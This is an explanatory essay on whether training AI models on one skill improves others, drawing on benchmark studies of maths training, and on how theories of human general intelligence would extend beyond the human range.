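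Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this more systematically. He compared downloadable reasoning models built on base models with equal perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially if a limit led developers to work harder on other ways of improving their models.

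Kaplan worries about that response too. According to oaoage, he argues that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, and that they could change the measured loss by training or testing a model differently. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so trends can be compared between companies but not levels.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kaplan says the proposal's limits would depend on "loss and other measurements", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed perplexity as "a good candidate for one such metric". Anthropic wants to track overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A high overall capability score would not be enough to determine either of the other two.

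## Does training an AI model on one kind of task improve the rest?

AI models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at others, but this doesn't show that improving one ability improves the rest. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

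Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is

score = c + e

where c is the same for all of a model's scores, e is specific to one benchmark, and c accounts for 79% of the variance. Every pair of benchmarks will then correlate at 0.79, the average in the July 2026 leaderboard. In the deep world, c is the underlying ability. In the contingent world, c could be the developer's budget, because a richer company can afford both a better maths team and a better coding team. The two worlds would come apart only if a company closed its maths team and kept the coding team. Its models would keep improving at maths in the deep world and stall in the contingent one.

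AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas language models improved at many tasks together. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the "contingent" world, in which abilities rise together because developers train models on many kinds of task. This is partly because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if good training on any subject improved every ability. But they might buy this material even if it also improved other abilities. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others give more direct evidence.

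### Pretraining

Training a model only to predict text improves many skills. According to Epoch AI, models pretrained this way on fairly unselected web pages overtook specialised models at one language task after another.

This is weaker evidence for the deep world than it looks, because a single training objective can cover many tasks. Web pages include recipes, proofs, computer code and arguments about football, and predicting each well takes different knowledge. A model trained on all of them might acquire one general ability or thousands of separate skills. Schooling raises the same difficulty, since children study many subjects at once. A better test would be to leave one subject out of the training text and see how much the model's performance in that subject falls.

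### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model only on maths problems and tested it on other kinds of task as well. They used two methods to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a downloadable model with about 14 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

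| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
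| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Detecting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on maths raised all eight of the other scores. Imitation improved competition maths almost as much, but lowered six of the eight.

The largest gain, 54.7 points in planning, is misleading. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model without further training scored 54.3 on ACPBench, not 10.7. Most of the gain therefore probably came from how the test was run. Models fresh from pretraining often give answers in a form that the scoring program can't read, and almost any further training may fix this.

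The planning test also dominates Huan and colleagues' measure of transfer, which divides the average percentage gain on a group of other tests by the average percentage gain on maths tests. For reinforcement learning, they put this ratio at about 80% on the four reasoning tests outside maths. Without the planning test, it falls to about 15%.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with 48,000 of the same maths problems, and found gains on eight of 14 tests outside maths and losses on six. They also trained a version of the Qwen model on a mixture that included 5,000 coding problems, and trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on maths alone. These are some of the changes, in percentage points:

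| Test | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | +18.8 | +31.9 | +2.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | +5.9 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.9 | +7.3 | −2.2 |
| Planning | +11.8 | +17.8 | −4.3 |
| Common sense about time | +13.5 | +21.7 | −8.4 |
| Following instructions | −6.6 | −9.5 | −1.2 |
| Using software tools | −8.2 | −10.3 | +9.3 |
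| Refusing requests when appropriate | −8.4 | −4.7 | −1.7 |

The Qwen model's gains in coding, science and planning appear in both studies, so they are probably real. The smaller changes are less reliable. For example, training on maths raised the score for following instructions by 0.8 points in the first study and lowered it by 6.6 in the second, although both studies started from the same model.

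Gemma improved on only four of the 14 tests outside maths. This is weak evidence against transfer, because Gemma also improved very little at maths itself and so had little to transfer. Unlike the Qwen model, it had already been trained to follow instructions, so it may have had less to gain from learning how to present an answer.

### Transfer in one direction

*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports uneven gains across subjects in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning in any of four subjects improved the model's maths. Training in other subjects helped somewhat with science but did little for logic and puzzles, which mostly improved when the model trained on them directly. If one ability lay behind every task, training on any subject should help with all the others.

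Maths may improve so easily because these models already learned a lot of it in pretraining. Practice at reasoning step by step, on almost any subject, could then help them use what they know. This transfer would be useful but limited, since it could not supply skills the models hadn't learned in pretraining.

Some apparent transfer between subjects also comes from a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model guides a student model on answers the student has written. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students trained this way on coding or science questions generally got better at maths without seeing any maths questions. Changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject. The students were probably picking up the teacher's general way of reasoning, so the result does not show that learning to code is enough to improve maths.

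### How training can suppress a skill

Cheng and colleagues compared how the Qwen model solved 240 problems before and after reinforcement learning on maths. They collected 16 answers to each problem and used another AI model to sort them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the model went from using three strategies before training to using the same one in all 16 answers afterwards.

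About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same problem. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the untrained model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

Cheng and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which an AI first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that work on the training problems. In the limiting case, it eliminates all the others and keeps the relative chances of the favoured ones unchanged. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is then

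chance after training = chance of a strategy that is favoured and works / chance of a favoured strategy

where both chances on the right are those before training.

The same training can help a model with one task and harm it on another, even if the model has enough capacity for both. Suppose that a model facing a new problem uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that maths training eliminates C without changing the ratio of A to B. If only B works on the new problem, the chance of success rises from 30% to 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero.

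Imitation is riskier in this model because it favours only the strategies the teacher demonstrates. If the teacher always used A, the trained model would also fail on problems that need B. This may be why imitation harmed Gemma more than Qwen. The teacher was a larger Qwen model, and its strategies were probably closer to the smaller Qwen's than to Gemma's. After imitation, Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests outside maths.

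Narrowing a model's strategies can even reduce the number of maths problems it solves when given many attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, maths training raised the Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 27 and the trained model only 25. By contrast, on BoxNet, a task the untrained model rarely got right, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

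### Do models lose skills because they run out of room?

A network of fixed size might also lose old skills because it has no room left for them, as Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources would suggest. If lack of room caused the losses, they should persist when a model trains on old and new material together, and they should be smaller in larger models.

Most of the losses in these experiments do not seem to come from a lack of capacity. Huan and colleagues trained the same network in maths by imitation and by reinforcement learning. It reached about the same level in competition maths either way, but its coding score fell by 7.8 points after imitation and rose by 10.9 after reinforcement learning. The network evidently had enough capacity for both skills.

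Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less harm because it disturbs the model's internal representations less. Their measurements support this only partly. On the four tests that need little reasoning, the average disturbance was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation (38.2). Yet the average score on those tests rose from 45.7 to 53.2 after reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 after imitation.

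The training settings may matter as much as the method. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for imitation as for reinforcement learning. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Imitation also taught their Qwen model much more competition maths, raising its score to 63.0, compared with 33.1 for reinforcement learning. Some of the extra forgetting could therefore have come from larger changes to the model, and imitation with a lower learning rate might have caused less of it.

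Some scores may have fallen because of limits on answer length rather than forgetting. After imitation, the Qwen model's score on one science test fell from 42.2 to exactly 0, but its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 42.4 to 56.1, so it can't have forgotten all its science. The first test allowed answers only about an eighth as long as the second did, and a model that had learned to reason at length may have reached the limit before it gave an answer.

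Mixing some pretraining text into the new training material also reduces forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that models forget most, and that this mixing helps most, when the new material differs greatly from the pretraining text, as a set of maths exercises did. The added text could also improve performance on the new material, especially in small models, because it kept them from fitting the new examples too closely. If the models had forgotten simply because they had run out of capacity, keeping the old skills should have made the new ones worse.

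The results from mixing maths and coding problems support the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same, so the model that also practised coding had slightly less practice at maths, but it still did better than the maths-only model on all four maths tests. The mixture did not remove every loss, and the scores for following instructions and using tools fell further. But the added problems were about coding, so this doesn't show whether practising those two skills would have protected them.

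There is less evidence about model size. When Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 existing models, the training method predicted losses more consistently than size did, but the models also differed in many other ways. A direct test would give models of several sizes the same training and compare what they forgot. All the models in these experiments were small by current standards. Any finite network must eventually run out of capacity, and these results cannot show how close the leading models are to that point.

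### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in maths and coding. Progress on tasks that are hard to score could therefore help show how far the benefits of this training extend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, looked at both kinds of task in November 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on publicly available models. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. On its original tasks, the length that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. METR's update adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that gains on checkable tasks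 have continued.

Models are also improving at tasks that are harder to score. In one such task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged their work. According to Newsroom America, models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, though the staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

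These gains could have come from training on checkable tasks, as we would expect in the deep world. But developers may also have trained their models on tasks that need judgement, using people or other models to score the answers. Better pretraining could have improved both kinds of task. Designing a test of AI also involves writing code, so better coding could raise the scores without any improvement in judgement. Outsiders usually don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell how much each factor contributed.

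Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. The gap might mean that training on checkable tasks does little to improve performance on other tasks, or only that the real work is harder.

The rate of improvement may be more informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, which developers have targeted with reinforcement learning. It did not find a speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test whose format has received less of this training. In a deep world, we would expect the acceleration to be more general. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis might have missed a real acceleration.

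### Compared with training people

Maths training seems to spread further in these models than working memory training does in people, which has produced no convincing gain in reasoning in trials with active control groups. It also does more damage, since a short period of maths training by imitation cut a model's score for following instructions from 69 to 42, while people who trained their working memory generally did no worse on untrained tests. The comparison is unfair, though, because the people in these trials already knew how to take a test, while a model fresh from pretraining may improve simply by learning to finish its reasoning and state an answer. Similarly, a well-read person who has never sat an exam might get better marks in many subjects after being taught how to work through exam questions, even without learning anything new about most of those subjects.

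## Which explanation predicts that abilities keep rising together beyond the human range?

All the leading explanations of the positive manifold allow abilities to rise together past the highest human level, but only under certain conditions, and some predict that they would soon stop doing so. Nobody can test this on people, so the best available method is to work out what each explanation implies for a mind beyond the human range. If an ability follows a bell curve, the best of the world's 8 billion people should be about 6.3 standard deviations above average in it.

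### Raising a common cause

If one property of the brain helps cause every ability, raising it should raise them all. Suppose each ability correlates at 0.67 with this property, as in a typical battery of tests. Each extra standard deviation of the property then adds 0.67 of a standard deviation to every ability. The property does not affect the part specific to each ability, so a mind's abilities still vary around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.74.

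| Level of the cause, in standard deviations above average | Average level of the abilities | Share of abilities in which this mind beats the best living person |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.4 | 10% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 70% |
| 12 | 8.0 | 99% |

On this account, a mind could be better than everyone at nearly everything and still have strengths and weaknesses.

Abilities will keep rising together beyond the human range only if the cause they share can keep rising and continues to limit performance. A report that takes nine minutes to think through and one minute to type will take 1.9 minutes if thinking becomes ten times faster, but no increase in thinking speed can bring it below one minute. Similarly, mental speed or brain size might explain many of the differences between people but stop mattering once a mind has enough of it. Psychologists have not agreed on what the cause is, so they can't say how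 far it could rise.

### Strengthening many small elements

In Thomson's sampling theory, a test score is the total strength of the bonds the test uses, so improving a bond helps every test that draws on it. If a mind had 1,000 bonds and each test used a random 450, strengthening 100 random bonds by one standard deviation each would raise every test score by about 2.1 standard deviations. If one test used all 100 of the strengthened bonds, its score would rise by 4.7 standard deviations, and the others would still rise by about 2.1.

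The theory could also leave a lot of room above the human range. Conway and colleagues describe a modern version in which people with more bonds have greater mental capacity. If a coin toss decided whether a person had each of 1,000 bonds, the average person would have 500, and the best of 8 billion people would have only about 600. A mind with all 1,000 would be 32 standard deviations above average and would get the highest possible score on every test.

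Under this theory, abilities can keep rising together until the bonds run out, but only if the improved bonds are a fair sample of the whole mind. If an engineer strengthened only the bonds used for language, spatial tests that did not use them would not improve.

### Widening a bottleneck

Process overlap theory predicts broad gains that eventually run out. Kovacs and Conway (2019) write that efficient executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, do not guarantee success on a test. They cite the worst-performance rule, the finding that people's worst performance on a task, such as their slowest reactions, predicts *g* better than their best performance does. This suggests that *g* partly reflects how often mental lapses occur, and that number can't fall below zero.

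Someone's executive processes might be good enough for 90% of questions, their verbal processes for 80% and their spatial processes for 50%. Multiplying the chances gives scores of 72% on verbal questions and 45% on spatial ones. Perfect executive processes would raise these scores to 80% and 50%. After that, only better verbal or spatial processes could raise them, so on questions like these, abilities would stop rising together not far above the level of able people.

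Harder questions could bring the bottleneck back. In a simple version of the theory's full equation, the chance that one set of processes suffices is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability in those processes and b is the difficulty of the question. The table gives the chance of solving a question with a difficulty of 4.

| Executive ability | Specific ability | Chance of success |
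|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 10.5% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 11.9% |
| 6 | 6 | 77.6% |

Raising executive ability from 2 to 6 makes success more than seven times as likely, and the same would be true of hard questions of every kind. Raising it above 6 adds almost nothing unless the specific ability rises too. The account therefore predicts repeated bursts of broad improvement as a mind moves on to harder problems, with specific skills limiting each burst.

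In Conway and colleagues' version of the theory, one spatial process can also make up for another, but verbal processes cannot make up for spatial ones. A mind far better than people at most kinds of thinking would therefore still fail any task that required the one kind it was weak at.

### Spillover between abilities

Mutualism predicts that improving one ability will raise the others by less. If two abilities help each other with coupling m, raising the first one's limit by 10 raises that ability by 10/(1 − m²) and the other by 10m/(1 − m²):

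| Coupling | Gain in the first ability | Change in the second |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 10.7 | −2.7 |
| 0.25 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 0.99 | 502.5 | 497.5 |

When the coupling is 0.25, the value that gives a realistic human correlation, most of the benefit stays with the improved ability. As the coupling approaches 1, both gains grow without limit and become nearly equal. When the coupling is negative, one ability rises and the other falls, as the opposition claim describes.

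The same thing happens with more abilities. In the simulation with 16 abilities coupled at 0.05, raising one limit by 10 raises that ability by 11.4 and each of the others by 1.9. Raising all 16 limits by 10 raises every ability by 40. So if mutualism is right, the way to move a whole mind far beyond the human range is to improve many abilities at once.

Adding new abilities can also make growth unbounded. With n abilities and equal couplings of strength m, this happens when (n − 1)m reaches 1. At a coupling of 0.05, 20 abilities settle at a stable level, but adding a 21st makes growth unbounded. Van der Maas and colleagues call unbounded growth unrealistic, quoting the ecologist Robert May's description of it as an "orgy of mutual benefaction". They also mention research in which a little random disturbance was enough to prevent it. A real mind would presumably run out of time or energy,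 which the equations leave out. Unbounded growth is therefore a sign that the model no longer applies, and a poor reason to expect limitless intelligence.

The weak results of training are compatible with modest spillover. In the 2013 meta-analysis, training raised verbal working memory by about 0.8 standard deviations. Reasoning should then rise by 0.20 if two abilities are coupled at 0.25, or by about 0.13 in the model with 16 abilities. The later estimate for n-back training with active controls was a gain of 0.09, with a confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.25. That interval includes both predictions, but it also includes zero, so it doesn't support mutualism over no transfer. If the training had instead strengthened a common cause or a random share of all Thomson's bonds, reasoning should have risen about as much as working memory, by 0.8. If it had strengthened only the bonds that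 the working memory tests use, reasoning should have risen by 45% as much, or 0.36. Both figures are outside the interval.

This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies and a few weeks of training leaves little time for spillover to build up. Training might also raise a score without raising the ability's limit. Under the model, the gain would then fade, along with any spillover. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) consider it a strength of the model that weak links are enough to produce the positive manifold, since improving one ability often helps only related ones.

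An ability's high loading on *g* does not show that improving it would improve the others. In one of van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, the ability with the highest loading had the largest positive effect on the others, but in another it benefited most from them. If an ability only benefits from the others, improving it would not improve them, however strongly it correlates with them.

### Removing harmful mutations

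If harmful mutations cause much of the manifold, removing them should raise many abilities together until no harmful mutations are left. In the earlier example, the average person carried 500 such mutations, with a standard deviation of about 22. Among 8 billion people, even the person with the fewest would carry about 360, so someone with none would be far outside the human range. If differences in the number of mutations accounted for 1% of the variance in each ability, and the mutations' effects added up, removing them all would raise each ability by 2.2 standard deviations. If they accounted for 10%, the gain would be 7.1 standard deviations, enough to take an average person past the best living person in each ability.

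After that, further improvement would need changes that evolution had not already favoured, and some of these might improve one ability at the expense of another. Differences in mutation load may have hidden such tradeoffs, which could then become visible.

The genetic evidence does not clearly support gains this large. Researchers counted rare variants in the protein-coding parts of people's DNA and found no link between the count and ability in childhood or old age. Another team found more rare variants in people selected for high ability than in a comparison group, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Larger deletions and duplications of DNA tend to go with lower ability, but many are very rare.

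### Computing power and separately bought skills

AI models have no mutations, but a bug in the training software might similarly hold back every ability until someone fixed it. For AI, it matters more whether developers improve a shared resource, such as computing power, or pay for each skill separately.

Suppose a company can spend the same amount of money either on computing power, which would raise 100 abilities by 1 point each, or on coding alone, which would raise coding by 20 points. Computing power would produce five times as much total improvement, but the company might still choose coding if its customers mostly want coding. Abilities would then rise together only as far as customers wanted them to.

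Training each skill separately may also become harder beyond the human level, because developers can no longer get better examples from experts. Computers can still check answers in maths and coding, but in tasks that need judgement, people may struggle to tell a very good answer from an even better one. If skills are separate, models should therefore surpass people most where answers are easy to check, whereas if a shared resource matters most, skills that nobody has specially trained should keep improving too.

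Even if skills are separate, revenue from one could fund training in another. A company with a good coding model could spend the revenue on training its next model in maths. Its models' abilities would then rise together even if learning to code didn't improve their maths. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a similar process in people, in which someone who plays basketball well attracts better coaching and so improves further.

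In *Reflections on 2025*, the AI researcher Albanie makes a case for computing power as the shared resource. Octopuses and crows have very different brains and evolved their intelligence separately, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on one particular design. Albanie recounts the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that intelligence depends on the amount of computation. Moravec estimated that the human optic nerve performs about ten billion edge-detecting operations per second, and found that Stanford's computers at the time fell short of it by a factor of more than a million.

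This is some evidence that computation helps minds of very different designs. However, an octopus opening a bottle and a crow solving a puzzle do not show that more computation would improve the same abilities in both animals.

### One species with one kind of brain

The human correlations come from a single species, whose members nearly all have working vision, long-term memory and language. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander defended intelligence as a coherent and useful idea for thinking about AI, partly by citing the "bitter lesson", the observation that adding computing power has usually worked better than building in human knowledge. One critic replied that human abilities correlate largely because people share the same basic architecture, while AI systems may lack whole parts of it. GPT-4 would probably do very well on a written test about football but couldn't play at all, whereas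 a trained monkey might manage some of a physical test but would fail the written one. The critic thought it made little sense to ask whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car was more intelligent.

Another participant answered that neurons have much the same design throughout one brain, but that this design varies from person to person. Better neurons would improve every part of the brain, which might explain why *g* correlates even with reaction speed and shooting accuracy. Computing power and efficient software could play the same role in AI. He also expected models that handle both images and text to gain many of the missing abilities soon. Models have since gained some of them, so the examples from 2023 are weaker now.

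Correlations between people can only reveal causes that vary between people. Differences in oxygen supply explain almost none of the variation in healthy people's test scores, yet without oxygen every score would fall to zero. Something that all humans have, such as language, could likewise be essential to every ability and contribute nothing to *g*. The causes that do vary between people might also be unimportant for getting beyond the human range.

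Even within one species, the human data are a poor guide to extreme levels. On the German estimate of differentiation, an ability rises by 0.67*g* − 0.046*g*². For someone one standard deviation above average in *g*, this differs from a straight line by only 0.05. At 7.3 standard deviations, the straight line puts the ability 4.9 above average and the curve puts it at 2.4. Past that point the curve turns down, which would mean that more *g* makes people worse at everything. Tucker-Drob's curve for adults' fluid reasoning turns down even sooner, at 2.8 standard deviations. Neither downturn is a believable prediction about very able minds, because both come from fitting a simple curve to people mostly near the average and extending it to levels with little or no data.

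### Yudkowsky on *g* and general intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, treats *g* as some evidence for general intelligence but not as the main argument for it. He defines general intelligence as whatever lets humans learn a huge variety of things that evolution did not prepare them for. Beavers build dams and bees build hives by instinct, while people can learn to design both. He thinks *g* would probably not exist without this capacity. He also mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who was more productive across several fields than other academics of his time.

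How strongly *g* supports a general capacity depends on how likely the positive manifold would be without one. If the manifold were 95% likely with a general capacity and 60% likely without one, finding it would raise the probability that the capacity exists from 50% to only about 61%. The 60% is a guess, but the probability should not be very low, since sampling and mutualism can both produce a manifold from separate abilities.

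Yudkowsky's main evidence is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He compares studying *g* to trying to build the first aeroplane by asking why some pigeons fly better than others, when the useful question is how birds stay up at all. Humans can land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but chimpanzees can do neither. He takes this as much stronger evidence than *g* that apparently unrelated tasks require some of the same mental work.

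This comparison is more relevant than *g* to minds beyond the human range because it involves a large difference in ability. But it covers only two species, and the cause of the human advantage could be fairly narrow. Young children do about as well as chimpanzees on some physical problems and much better on social ones. Perhaps humans are mainly better at learning from one another, and language and culture turned that into an advantage at almost everything. In mutualism's terms, learning from others would be an ability that greatly helps the rest. This would not show whether another large improvement of this kind is possible.

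Yudkowsky accepts that some skills are separate, since a program can play perfect noughts and crosses without being able to do anything else. At the other extreme, anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one. He thinks much of the disagreement about general intelligence is over where other pairs of skills, such as engineering and understanding people, fall between these extremes. The positive manifold does not measure where a pair falls, because two skills can correlate strongly across people even if a mind could be built with only one of them.

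### Observations that would separate the accounts

Van der Maas and colleagues think a common cause, sampling and mutualism may all play a part in human intelligence, so abilities could follow one pattern at first and another later. The most useful observations would come from improving only one thing and watching what happens to abilities that nobody targeted.

| Account | Prediction beyond the human range | Observation that would favour it |
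|---|---|---|
| Common cause | All abilities rise while the cause can still increase and still limits them | Raising one measured property improves every ability in proportion to its loading |
| Sampling | Each ability rises in proportion to the improved elements it uses | Gains match the overlap between tasks, with no single property behind them |
| Process overlap | Broad gains run out until specific processes improve or problems get harder | Better executive processes help with every kind of task, then stop helping |
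| Mutualism | Improving one ability raises the others by less, and broad improvement adds up | Long training in one subject gradually improves others, after a delay |
| Mutation load | Abilities rise together until no harmful mutations remain, after which tradeoffs may appear | Removing mutations improves many abilities, with smaller gains as fewer remain |
| Shared computing power in AI | Most abilities keep rising, including untrained ones | More computation improves skills that the training left out |
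| Separately bought skills in AI | Models go furthest beyond people where developers spend most and can check answers | A skill stalls when developers stop paying for it, while the others keep improving |
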